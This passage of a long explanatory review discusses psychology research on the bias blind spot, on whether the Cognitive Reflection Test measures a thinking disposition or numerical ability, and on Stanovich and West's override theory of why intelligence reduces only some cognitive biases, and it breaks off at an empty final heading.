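| AOT, experiment 1 | .16 | −.22 | −.12 |
| AOT, experiment 2 | .19 | −.02 | .16 |

In the first experiment, more able people gave themselves lower bias ratings than less able people gave themselves, but the two groups rated others about the same. In the second, the two groups rated themselves about the same, but more able people rated others as more biased. The blind spot score is the rating of others minus the rating of oneself, so it can't distinguish these two patterns. If a typical person rates others 5 and themselves 4, a more able person can get a score of 2 either by rating themselves 3 or by rating others 6.

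By a rough calculation, the change between experiments is too large to be due to chance. The experiments differed in several ways that might explain it. In the first, people rated themselves and then others on each bias in turn, but in the second they rated themselves and others in separate blocks. Everyone in the second experiment had also just completed a series of bias problems and the ability test. More able people may therefore have thought that other participants would struggle with those problems, but this is a guess. The idea that clever people flatter themselves fits only the first experiment. Mandel and colleagues recommend that future studies analyse the two ratings separately, and think that not doing so may help explain why earlier results disagreed.

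### Are able people simply right?

More intelligent people might rate themselves as less biased because they are less biased. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion make this argument. People's self-ratings are usually proved wrong by showing that a whole group can't be less biased than its own average, but one commenter points out that this proof doesn't apply when only the more intelligent half of the group claims to be less biased.

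West and colleagues anticipated the objection. They asked mainly about biases that earlier work had found to be unrelated to ability, then tested the students on those same biases. They found very little evidence that the abler students were less biased. Their explanation is that able people usually do better than others on mental tasks and expect to be less biased too. That expectation is sensible in general but wrong for these biases.

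The commenter replies that each bias was measured very roughly, with only one or two questions, and that more able students did show less bias on three of the nine questions. One of the three concerned myside bias, on which most studies find no such advantage. But on two of the biases that more able students resisted better, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and myside bias, they did not have significantly larger blind spots. They may therefore have been right that they were less biased overall without knowing which biases they were less prone to.

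Mandel and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their second experiment, in which more able people showed weaker bias on three of six tasks. If people's ratings reflected real self-knowledge, those with a larger blind spot for a particular bias should have shown less of that bias. This was true only of the halo effect. For the three biases that were weaker in more able people, actual performance didn't explain the link between ability and blind spot. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that able people are simply right to see themselves as less biased than others.

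That seems a little too firm. Each participant saw only one version of each problem (a between-subjects design), so Mandel and colleagues couldn't measure individual bias directly. They estimated it by comparing each answer with the average answer to the other version. In the anchoring problem, for example, participants guessed the height of the tallest redwood after considering either 85 or 1,000 feet. Someone who saw the 1,000-foot version and guessed high would look biased, even if they already believed that redwoods are very tall. With such a noisy measure, the study could easily have missed a real connection.

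Scopelliti and colleagues used a longer test of decision-making, with six sections on topics including framing, overconfidence and sunk costs. In a sample of 100 people, none of the sections correlated significantly with the bias blind spot, and the correlations ranged from .02 to .14. Good decision-makers are therefore unlikely to make up most of the people with large blind spots, but they could make up a few of them.

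### The wording of the question

Mandel and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that the blind spot may come partly from how researchers ask about it. A typical item begins by saying that psychologists have found that people tend to show a certain bias, then asks participants how much the average person shows it. Participants have just read that people tend to show the bias, so it would be odd to contradict that. The item gives them no such information about themselves.

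If this is what happens, ratings of others should cluster on the biased side of the scale, while ratings of self should vary more. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns. In their first experiment, 74% of people rated others above the midpoint on average, and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%.

These results are weaker support than they might seem. People who sincerely believed that others were more biased would also put others above the midpoint more often. Self-ratings could vary more because people differ and know more about themselves than about a stranger. Changing the wording to see whether the blind spot changed would have been a better test, but Mandel and colleagues didn't do this.

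In the first survey of Pronin's original study, students also rated one of their parents, and on seven of the eight biases they rated the parent no differently from themselves. Mandel and colleagues take this to mean that the blind spot fades when people judge someone they know well. Pronin and colleagues thought the students were just reluctant to claim superiority over a family member. *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) notes that it is still less well understood how people judge the biases of people they know and strongly like or dislike.

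Pronin and colleagues still found the blind spot when they changed "people" to "some people" in their later surveys, to put less pressure on participants to call others biased. In another experiment, students judged a real partner instead of an average person. Each pair took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student who had supposedly done well thought the test more valid. When asked how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test, students in those pairs rated their partner 4.30 out of 7 and themselves 3.57. A second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, showed no significant difference. The survey wording therefore probably inflates the blind spot but is unlikely to create all of it.

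The wording could also partly explain the link with ability. More able people may rate others as more biased because they read the description more carefully or are more willing to accept a research finding. That would fit Mandel's second experiment but not the first, in which ability made no difference to ratings of others.

### Taking advice and learning from training

Scopelliti and colleagues also looked at whether the blind spot affects what people do. In one experiment, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate they saw another person's guess and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice:

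weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 10 pounds, sees a guess of 20 and settles on 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. People with small blind spots (one standard deviation below average) gave it an average weight of 0.223, compared with 0.164 for people with large ones (one standard deviation above). Both groups mostly stuck to their own guesses, but people with larger blind spots were more likely to ignore the advice completely. The experiment didn't measure whether moving toward the advice made guesses more accurate, so it doesn't show how much accuracy people lost by sticking to their own guesses.

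The last experiment tested whether people with large blind spots benefit less from training. Half of the 297 participants read a short article that described the fundamental attribution error and suggested how to avoid it. People make this error when they explain someone's behaviour by personality even though the situation would have made almost anyone act the same way, for example when they assume that a writer paid to praise a politician must admire him. The other half read about an unrelated study of trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to reveal the error.

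The training significantly reduced errors only among people with blind spot scores below 2.55, a cutoff well above the average score. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that people who think they are relatively immune to bias are less likely to correct it, even when someone explains how.

Their own figures suggest a different explanation. Among people who had not read the training article, each extra point on the blind spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors. Those who had read it made about 3.5 errors out of nine, regardless of their blind spot score. If people with large blind spots had resisted the training, they should have made more errors than the others who received it. Instead, they seem to have gained less because they had less to correct. On this one bias, people who rated themselves as less biased than others were at least partly right.

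## Does the Cognitive Reflection Test measure a disposition or an ability?

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures both, but probably ability more than disposition. Researchers like it because it seems to let them observe directly whether people check their own thinking, which questionnaires can't do. High scorers in Hubeny and colleagues' studies were better at spotting false claims, but because the test measures both, this may reflect more careful habits of mind or just greater ability.

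### The three problems

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the test with three short problems.

| Problem | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Five machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
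| A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? | Day 24 | Day 47 |

If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*b* = 0.10
*b* = 0.05

If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. In the second problem, each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same five minutes. In the third, the patch doubles in size every day, so it covered half the lake the day before it covered the whole lake.

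Frederick thought people mostly get these problems wrong because they don't check the first answer that comes to mind, and gave four reasons. First, the tempting answers are by far the most common wrong ones. Second, people who got the bat-and-ball problem right had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and written 10. Third, people who answered 10 cents thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Fourth, people do much better on a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no answer comes to mind immediately, so people have to work it out.

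These are good reasons to think the problems tempt people, but they don't show why some people resist and others don't. Frederick defined cognitive reflection as an "ability or disposition", which leaves the question open.

Frederick's own results are consistent with the test measuring either a disposition or an ability. Among 3,428 people, average scores were highest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2.18 out of 3) and lowest at the University of Toledo (0.57), much as one would expect from an intelligence test. Scores correlated .44 with the SAT, .43 with a short IQ test that employers use, and only .22 with need for cognition. But 18% of the Princeton students solved none of the three problems, even though they could very likely do the arithmetic.

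### The case for a separate disposition

In 2011 Toplak, West and Stanovich gave the three problems to 346 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They dropped Frederick's instruction to try to answer as many as possible, which made the test a little less like an exam. More than half (55.8%) solved none of the problems.

The same people answered 15 standard problems that test for biases, including framing, sunk costs and the gambler's fallacy. They also answered five logic problems, some of which set belief against logic. In one, the premises were that all living things need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion was that roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Toplak and colleagues combined both sets of scores into one measure of rational thinking. The CRT correlated .49 with this measure, compared with .41 for an IQ score based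 on vocabulary and pattern problems.

The CRT also correlates with IQ, so it might predict rational thinking only because it is partly an IQ test. Toplak and colleagues checked this with a series of regressions, which find the formula that best predicts one score from others. They first predicted each student's rational thinking from IQ alone, which accounted for 17.3% of the variation between students. Then they added other measures one group at a time and recorded how much the predictions improved. A measure that predicts rational thinking only because it overlaps with IQ would improve them very little.

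| Measures, in the order added | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|
| IQ (vocabulary and patterns) | 17.3% |
| Executive function | 5.6% |
| Questionnaires on thinking dispositions | 2.1% |
| CRT | 11.2% |

Executive function is the mental control people use to switch between tasks, hold back an automatic response or keep information in mind. The questionnaires covered AOT, superstition and concern for the future. The CRT's three short problems still improved the predictions a good deal when they were added after all of these measures. When IQ was added last instead, it contributed only 4.2%.

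Toplak and colleagues concluded that the CRT measures people's tendency to be "cognitive misers", who settle for the first easy answer. On this view, the CRT measures how much of their mental power people use when an easy answer is available, while an IQ test measures how much they have.

That is a plausible reading of the 11.2%, but there are at least two others. IQ scores measure intelligence imperfectly, so two students with the same score may still differ in intelligence, and the CRT may pick up some of that difference. The regressions also had no proper measure of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, which vocabulary and pattern tests wouldn't capture. Numeracy could help students with both the CRT, which is made of number problems, and the 15 bias problems, many of which involve probability.

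One of the executive function tasks required students to keep adding pairs of digits. Toplak and colleagues moved this task into their measure of cognitive ability because it measures working memory, which overlaps heavily with intelligence. Ability alone then explained 22.7% of the variation, and the CRT still explained a further 10.8% when added last. The arithmetic in the task, as well as working memory, may have contributed to the 22.7%.

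The disposition questionnaires pose another problem for their conclusion. In this last analysis, the CRT alone accounted for about 24% of the variation in rational thinking. More than half of that overlapped with the ability measures, and less than an eighth overlapped with the questionnaires. If the CRT measures a thinking disposition, it is mostly not one that people report having. Toplak and colleagues consider this a strength of the test, since people can't earn a good score by claiming to be careful. But it also means that the evidence for a disposition is the variation left over after ruling out other explanations, so the case depends on how complete their list of explanations was.

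### Is it just a maths test?

Skill with numbers is the most obvious explanation to rule out. To solve a CRT problem, a person has to reject the tempting answer and then calculate the right one. Someone who says the ball costs 7 cents has managed only the first step. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making*, scored the two steps separately and found that numerical ability predicted good decisions. Knowing whether people had rejected the tempting answer didn't improve the predictions.

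People may also do badly because number problems make them nervous. *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection* reports that CRT scores are related to maths anxiety as well as maths ability. Frederick found that men outscored women (1.47 against 1.03), even when he took SAT maths scores into account. Women's errors were more often the tempting ones, and he suggested that men were more likely to reflect on their answers. Yet women reported that they deliberated longer before reaching conclusions. Maths anxiety might explain part of the gap even if men and women are equally willing to think.

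Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, compared CRT problems with ordinary maths problems. Their first study gave 252 online workers six CRT-style problems and 18 problems from a graduate admission test. Like the CRT-style problems, six of the 18 had a quick, tempting wrong answer, while the other 12 did not. In one of those six, people had to find the side of a square whose perimeter is 25. The answer is 6.25, but people tend to say 5.

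Attali and Bar-Hillel used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying traits are needed to explain who gets which problems right. If reflection is separate from maths ability, the CRT problems should form their own factor. When they allowed for two factors, the correlation between them was .90. In a second study, of 1,286 people preparing for the admission test, it was .92.

Scores on short tests contain a lot of chance, which makes the correlation between two tests look smaller than the correlation between the traits behind them. In the second study, the raw correlation between CRT and maths scores was .66. The standard correction divides this by the square root of the two tests' reliabilities, which describe how consistently each test ranks people (1 would be perfect):

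.66 ÷ √(.64 × .81) = .66 ÷ .72 = .92

The estimated correlation of .92 is between two latent variables, each representing what one set of problems has in common after most of the measurement error is removed. Because the correlation was so high, Attali and Bar-Hillel saw no need for a separate trait called reflection.

They also found that having a tempting wrong answer did not make a problem a better predictor of performance on other reasoning tasks. In the first study, five CRT problems and the best five maths problems without a tempting answer both correlated .52 with those tasks. This comparison slightly favours the maths problems, because Attali and Bar-Hillel chose the best five of 12 after seeing the results. In the second study, the CRT problems predicted performance slightly better (.54 against .48), but the difference could be due to chance.

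Intelligence is the other rival explanation. In *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) pooled earlier studies, with up to 20,307 people per correlation. They found that general intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in cognitive reflection, and they found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. The other 31% might still partly reflect a disposition, but the analysis doesn't show that it does.

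### The two sides work together

Attali and Bar-Hillel later joined Frederick, Daniel Kahneman and Andrew Meyer in an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together. For *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), they gave 4,407 people eight CRT problems and eight similarly difficult maths problems that had no strongly tempting wrong answer. The corrected correlation between the two tests was .88, close to what Attali and Bar-Hillel had found, but two factors fitted the answers better than one.

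The collaborators then compared how well each test predicted other things. The maths test was better at predicting numeracy. The CRT was better at predicting the other three outcomes:

- beliefs, such as accepting evolution and rejecting the paranormal
- preferences about risk and about waiting for larger rewards
- answers to eight tricky questions that required little or no maths

The CRT still improved the predictions when the collaborators replaced people's maths scores with estimates of their scores on a perfectly reliable maths test. This largely answers the worry that the CRT improves predictions only by making up for a poor measure of maths ability. The collaborators jointly concluded that the CRT is "not just a math test", which reversed Attali and Bar-Hillel's earlier verdict.

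The choice of outcomes probably explains much of the reversal. In 2020, Attali and Bar-Hillel mostly tried to predict performance on reasoning problems, and they warned that such problems might draw on the same abilities as maths. Beliefs about evolution and astrology require no calculation, so maths ability is less likely to be the main predictor.

The preference result is less convincing than the others. For each choice, the option counted was the one that high CRT scorers had favoured in earlier research, such as taking a gamble to win more, so it isn't very surprising that the CRT predicted those preferences better than a maths test did. The tricky questions are better evidence. Like the CRT, they have tempting wrong answers, but they involve very little maths, and their corrected correlation with the CRT was .88.

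But whatever the CRT measures besides maths could still be intelligence. The collaboration didn't include a general intelligence test, and people could be good at tricky questions because they are bright. So the 2024 results contradict the claim that the CRT is only a maths test more directly than they contradict Otero and colleagues.

### Do reflective people decide differently?

If high scorers are people who stop and think, this should be observable. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, looked for it in a task with no tempting wrong answer. Each of 249 people in Cologne made about 250 choices between two shares. For each choice, they saw four experts' predictions and how often each expert was right.

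A rational chooser gives more weight to more accurate experts. Suppose one expert who is right 78% of the time favours share A, and two who are each right 60% of the time favour share B. The first expert's odds of being right are 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1. The other two each have odds of 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 2.25 to 1 if their errors are independent. A is therefore the better choice, even though more experts favour B.

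In a study by Glöckner and Jekel, scores on a seven-problem CRT correlated .32 with making rational choices. They also correlated .62 with scores on a 16-question intelligence test, well above Frederick's figures of about .44. A longer CRT is more reliable, which probably explains some of the difference. By a rough calculation, correcting for the CRT's remaining unreliability, but not the intelligence test's, would raise the correlation to about .74. When Glöckner and Jekel controlled for intelligence, age and sex, the link between the CRT and rational choices fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

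High CRT scorers weren't more confident in their choices. They also didn't take longer over them, although people who did take longer chose more rationally (.40). High scorers didn't describe themselves as noticeably more hardworking, thorough or prudent either.

Glöckner and Jekel also compared people's choices with the predictions of several models. The most accurate model assumes that people consider all the experts' predictions at once and choose the option that makes the most coherent picture. It matched 84% of choices among people who scored zero on the CRT, though there were only seven of them, and 91% among those with perfect scores. Low scorers were no more likely than high scorers to use shortcuts such as following the single best expert. High scorers seem to have used the same method as everyone else but made fewer mistakes.

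This counts against the idea that the CRT measures a general habit of slowing down to think. It counts less against the idea that it measures a narrower habit of catching tempting errors, because the share task contained none. But the CRT does contain them, and high scorers didn't spend significantly longer on it either. Speed is an imperfect measure of care, since an able person could check an answer and still finish as quickly as someone who didn't. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that high scorers simply take more care.

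### Removing the maths

Several researchers have tried to isolate reflection by using problems that don't require arithmetic. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, collected four such problems from lists of brainteasers and called them the CRT-2. In one, Emily's father has three daughters, and the first two are called April and May. People are tempted to say that the third is called June, but she is Emily. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of a verbal CRT, opens with a problem in which a runner overtakes the person in second place. Many people initially think the runner is now in first place, but the runner is in second.

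These problems clearly need less arithmetic, but that doesn't make them pure measures of a disposition. Attali and Bar-Hillel point out that other brainteasers have no obvious tempting answer. One gives the height and shoe size of a clerk in a butcher's shop and asks what he weighs (meat). Until someone compares the two kinds, we can't tell whether the tempting answer matters or some people are just good at riddles. Otero and colleagues found much the same pattern in verbal and numerical versions, with no separate reflection factor in either.

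### Problems people have seen before

The CRT only works as intended if the problems are new to test-takers, but the original three have become famous. In two groups of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, Thomson and Oppenheimer found that 62.6% and 94.0% had already seen at least one of them. Hardly anyone claimed to have seen decoy problems that were new, so these reports are fairly trustworthy. In another sample, people who remembered the problems averaged 1.90 out of 3, compared with 1.29 for those who didn't.

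Practice may not cause that difference. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) examines 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test up to 25 times, and argues that taking it again has little effect on scores. People who remember the bat and ball problem may already have been better at such problems.

Attali and Bar-Hillel accept that familiar problems still predict other measures well, but dispute that people still reflect on them. In data that Attali collected, typical answers to the original problems took as little as seven seconds, less time than answers to easy general knowledge questions. Correct answers also came faster than tempting wrong ones, but they should be slower if people had to reject 10 cents before reaching the correct answer of 5 cents. Many of these people were probably remembering the solution.

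This is a problem for the disposition theory, because if the test predicts just as well when people answer from memory, its predictions can't depend entirely on their catching an error at that moment. People who remember the right answer may still have reflected on it when they first saw the question. But remembering it, or looking it up and understanding it, could equally be a sign of intelligence.

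### Failing to check or failing to solve

People can get a CRT problem wrong because they never checked their answer, or because they suspected a mistake but couldn't fix it. Meyer, Attali and colleagues distinguished these cases by telling people which problems they got wrong and giving them an unexpected second chance. In the terms used for myside bias, this procedure turned an uncued task into a cued one.

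The average score rose from 2.7 out of 8 to 3.9, so people corrected an average of 1.2 of their 5.3 errors, less than a quarter. Frederick had written that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem is practically the same as solving it. If that were true of CRT problems in general, people should have corrected far more. Some of the eight problems are harder than the bat and ball, and some participants may not have tried very hard the second time. But it looks as though most errors weren't just failures to check.

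First-attempt scores predicted answers to the tricky questions without maths much better than second-chance scores did, while second-chance scores were better at predicting numeracy. The two predicted beliefs about equally well. Noticing an error without a warning therefore seems to be partly separate from being able to do the maths. This is the best evidence that the CRT measures something like a disposition, although noticing an error unprompted could also be a skill.

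A single person's score can't separate these possibilities. A high scorer may have rejected the tempting answers, remembered the right ones, or thought of the right ones first, as able people often do. A low scorer may be careless, bad at maths or anxious about it. The CRT is more informative in large studies that also measure intelligence and numeracy well, because researchers can then see whether it predicts anything beyond them. The correlations between the CRT and the bias blind spot were calculated without these controls, so they reveal little about the role of disposition. Even a real habit of checking answers to CRT questions might not extend to checking one's political opinions, because people have strong feelings about politics but not about the price of a ball.

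## Why does intelligence help against some biases and not others?

Intelligence seems to help most when a task makes it obvious that the first answer may be wrong. The second-chance experiment on the CRT gave people that warning and showed that noticing an error is partly separate from being able to fix it. Stanovich and West had already used much the same distinction in 2008 to explain why intelligence protects people from some biases and not others. Later tests have only partly supported their explanation. A rival explanation is that intelligent people often have nothing to correct because their first answer is already right.

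### Which biases go with ability

Across seven studies, Stanovich and West found that many biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, framing, base-rate neglect, myside bias and outcome bias. They also included omission bias, which is preferring a harm caused by doing nothing to a smaller harm caused by acting, and the sunk-cost effect, which is carrying on with something because of what you have already put into it. *The cognitive science of rationality* gives the example of the British and French governments, which kept developing Concorde after they realised it would lose money.

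In a further experiment, more able people were better at avoiding four other biases.

| Bias | What people do |
|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Count the winning outcomes and ignore how many outcomes there are in total |
| Probability matching | Spread their predictions in proportion to the odds instead of always predicting the likelier outcome |
| Belief bias | Judge whether an argument is logical by whether its conclusion is believable |
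| Matching bias in the four-card task | Test a rule by turning over the cards it mentions instead of the cards that could break it |

Probability matching leads people to make fewer correct predictions than they could, though it sounds sensible. Suppose a light comes on red 70% of the time and green 30%, in random order. Someone who always predicts red will be right 70% of the time, while someone who matches the probabilities, predicting red 70% of the time and green 30%, will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

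In a typical test of denominator neglect, people choose one of two trays, draw a marble from it without looking, and win a prize if the marble is black. The small tray has 1 black marble out of 10, and the large tray has 8 out of 100. Many people choose the large tray because it has more black marbles, even though it gives them an 8% chance of winning and the small tray gives them 10%. They can see all the numbers they need, and the question is clearly about odds.

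The conjunction effect, which was unrelated to ability, is much harder to notice while doing the task. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it with a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. In a between-subjects version, one group judges how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, and another judges how likely she is to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to give a higher figure for the feminist bank teller. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but each person judges only one of the two possibilities and so has no second figure to compare.

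### Knowledge, detection and override

Stanovich and West explain the difference by breaking a correct answer into steps. The person must first have the relevant knowledge, such as how to use the base rate in the virus problem.

The person must also notice that the knowledge applies. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) discusses the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer two, even though Noah took them. Presumably most of these people know the story and would say Noah if asked whose ark it was.

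Finally, the person must sustain an override long enough to work out a better answer. This takes control of attention, and Stanovich and West expect ability to matter most at this step. Ability therefore makes a visible difference only if people attempt an override.

As an invented example, suppose everyone has the relevant knowledge. Among those who notice that it applies, 80% of the more able and 40% of the less able override their intuitive answer. If the task gives no hint and only 10% of each group notice, 8% of the more able and 4% of the less able answer correctly, a difference a study could easily miss. If the task gives a clear warning and 90% notice, the figures rise to 72% and 36%. Both groups are as good at overriding as before, but far more people notice that they need to.

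In a cued task, people are told to set their own beliefs aside. Stanovich and his colleagues have used cued syllogisms, with instructions to suppose that the premises are true even if they appear false. In one, the premises are that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. It follows that cigarettes are good for the health, so people have to accept the conclusion as valid while knowing it is false. More able people are better at this. The same researchers also ran uncued experiments, in which students graded arguments about abortion without being told to set their own opinions aside. Greater ability didn't reduce the bias in those experiments.

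The comparison fits the theory, but it isn't a clean test. Syllogisms have provably correct answers and arguments about abortion don't, so the two tasks differ in more than their instructions. A better test keeps the problems the same and changes only the instructions. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) reports that Evans, Handley, Neilens and Over did this in 2010. Instructions to reason logically made people more accurate, but only if they were high in cognitive capacity. The theory predicts this, because the instructions can help only people who are able to follow them.

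The difference between the two lists of biases may instead come from how researchers measured them. Stanovich and West found several classic biases to be independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, where any link with ability is hard to detect. Researchers can score tasks such as syllogisms person by person, over many problems, which makes a correlation with intelligence much easier to find. *Overemphasized "g"* argues that anyone who wants to separate rationality from intelligence must first show that measures of bias are reliable and correlate with one another. Between-subjects problems can't meet that standard, because they give no individual scores.

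### Six biases measured the same way

Mandel's second experiment helps separate these explanations because it used a between-subjects design for all six of its biases. Mandel and colleagues chose two biases that had shrunk with higher ability in 2008 (outcome bias and belief bias) and two that hadn't (anchoring and the conjunction effect). They also included the halo effect and self-serving bias, which is taking credit for successes while blaming failures on something else. For each bias, they tested whether the gap between answers to the two versions of the problem shrank as ability rose.

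| Bias | Smaller in more able people? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Yes | .001 |
| Belief bias | Yes | .005 |
| Anchoring | Yes | .030 |
| Conjunction effect | No | above .30 |
| Halo effect | No | above .30 |
| Self-serving bias | No | above .30 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if ability made no difference. People with higher ability showed less belief bias even in a between-subjects design, so whether it counts as a bias that ability reduces doesn't depend on how researchers score it.

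Mandel and colleagues describe their results as a partial replication of the 2008 paper, with anchoring as the exception, but they seem to have misclassified outcome bias. The 2008 abstract lists it as uncorrelated with ability, and Stanovich and West did so again in 2014. Mandel and colleagues may have been thinking of a particular result within the seven studies rather than the paper's overall conclusion. By Stanovich and West's classification, the replication succeeded for belief bias and the conjunction effect and failed for anchoring and outcome bias.

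The failure on outcome bias is more serious than the one on anchoring. With six tests, a common correction for chance findings lowers the threshold for significance from .05 to about .008. The results for outcome bias and belief bias meet that threshold, but the result for anchoring doesn't. In West, Meserve and Stanovich's study of the blind spot, more able students also showed less outcome bias. Ability therefore probably does reduce outcome bias, despite the 2008 paper's conclusion.

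Intelligence reduces some biases much more than others. By a rough calculation from Mandel's figures (assuming the usual coding of the two versions), the outcome bias gap was about 1.4 rating points among people one standard deviation below average in ability and about 0.5 among people one standard deviation above. For anchoring, two groups read different numbers before guessing the height of the tallest redwood. The gap between their guesses shrank only from about 750 feet to 560, so people well above average in ability were still badly misled by the number they had read.

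The results may differ from those of 2008 partly because the participants differed. According to a comment in the online discussion *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, the students in the original research came mostly from the upper half of SAT takers. Mandel's participants were adults aged 18 to 60, about a third of whom had no college diploma, so their abilities probably varied more, making a weak correlation easier to detect.

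The anchoring result may also depend more on knowledge than on override. Someone who already knows roughly how tall redwoods grow needs to rely less on the number in the question, and more able people have probably learned more such facts. Stanovich and West's theory can accommodate this, but it means ability can matter at the knowledge step too.

Outcome bias is harder for the theory to explain. In a typical problem, people read about a surgeon's decision to operate and whether the patient survived, then rate the decision. They aren't told to ignore the result. Perhaps asking about the decision is enough of a hint for an able reader. But if researchers can find a hint in any task where ability turns out to help, the theory can explain any result. To test it properly, they would have to classify tasks as cued or uncued before seeing the data.

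### What helps people notice

If ability matters mainly for the override, something else should determine who notices that an override is needed. In Stanovich's model, that is the role of the reflective mind, so actively open-minded thinking (AOT) should help when a task gives no warning. Mandel's experiment offers little support for this. AOT was associated with a smaller bias only on the outcome problem (p = .026), and that result isn't significant after correcting for six tests either.

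Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, had more success by measuring how confident people usually felt about their answers and how confident they needed to feel before acting on a decision, rather than asking them how open-minded they were. The researchers expected people who felt less sure, or who demanded more certainty, to check for errors more often. Among 250 people who took seven tests, including the CRT and a test of framing, both tendencies were associated with better performance, as was reasoning ability. This supports the idea that checking for errors contributes separately from reasoning ability, although confidence is only indirect evidence of checking.

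Noticing a bias may depend on knowledge. Šrol and De Neys compared several predictors of who detects a bias, including cognitive skills, numeracy and readiness to think analytically. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reports that knowledge of logical principles was the best predictor. Someone who knows a rule well is more likely to sense that an answer breaks it, so knowing and noticing are less separate than in Stanovich and West's scheme.

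### When the first answer is right

The override theory assumes that people who answer correctly usually start with the wrong answer and then correct it. Researchers developed the two-response method to test this assumption (described in Beucler, 2026). People give the first answer that comes to mind, under time pressure and while doing another mental task, such as remembering a pattern of dots. The time pressure and second task are meant to leave them too little time and working memory to deliberate. They can then think for as long as they like before giving a final answer.

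| First answer | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The person corrected a bad intuition |
| Right | Right | The intuition was already good |
| Wrong | Wrong | The person didn't try to correct it, or failed |
| Right | Wrong | Thinking longer made things worse |

Bago and De Neys found in *Fast logic?* that people who ended up with the right answer had often given it at the start. This counts against the override theory, which predicts that most correct final answers follow wrong first ones. Beucler's experiments with the Moses question also challenge the assumption that people can avoid the error only by deliberately correcting it.

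Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, used the method to find out where ability matters. In two studies with classic reasoning problems, cognitive capacity correlated .44 with giving a correct first answer and .22 with correcting a wrong one, which correspond to about 19% and 5% of the variation. More able people were better at correcting themselves, as Stanovich and West would expect, but their main advantage was that their first answers were more often correct.

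The comparison may somewhat exaggerate that advantage. People can only correct a first answer that was wrong, and the most able people gave fewer wrong first answers. The correlation for corrections therefore rests on less data from the people who should be best at correcting, which could make it look weaker than it is.

The quick answers also may not really be intuitive. Remembering a pattern of dots takes up some of a person's working memory, but someone with plenty of it may have enough left to work out an easy problem in the time allowed. Some of the correct "intuitions" could then be fast deliberation, and they would correlate with ability for the reason proposed in the override theory.

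Thompson and colleagues' results make this less likely, though they didn't use the two-response method. In their first experiment, 112 students judged 64 short arguments, and a word on the screen indicated whether to judge by logic or by belief. One argument was: all cannons are pooblings, no pooblings are weapons, therefore some cannons are weapons. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow. When logic and belief conflicted, the least able quarter of the students were more accurate when told to judge by belief, and the more able when told to judge by logic. Logic seemed to interfere with the able students' judgments of belief, as statistics did in the stereotype problems.

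In the second experiment, which used those problems, half of the students had to answer as soon as the screen turned red after five seconds. They missed the deadline on 27% of their answers, so they were under real time pressure. The deadline lowered accuracy a little overall but left the pattern of interference much the same. If able students had been relying on rapid deliberation, the deadline should have lowered their accuracy more on problems where the statistics and the stereotype conflicted. Thompson and colleagues still allow that able people may do such calculations quickly and efficiently.

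Thompson and colleagues grouped students by a combination of an intelligence test, numeracy, the CRT and AOT, so the good intuitions of the high-capacity group could partly reflect numeracy or thinking dispositions as well as intelligence. The problems were also fairly simple, and many used statistics as lopsided as 997 people out of 1,000, which hardly require calculation. Thompson and colleagues expect override to matter more on harder problems, where even able people are unlikely to see the answer at once.

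### What is left of the override theory

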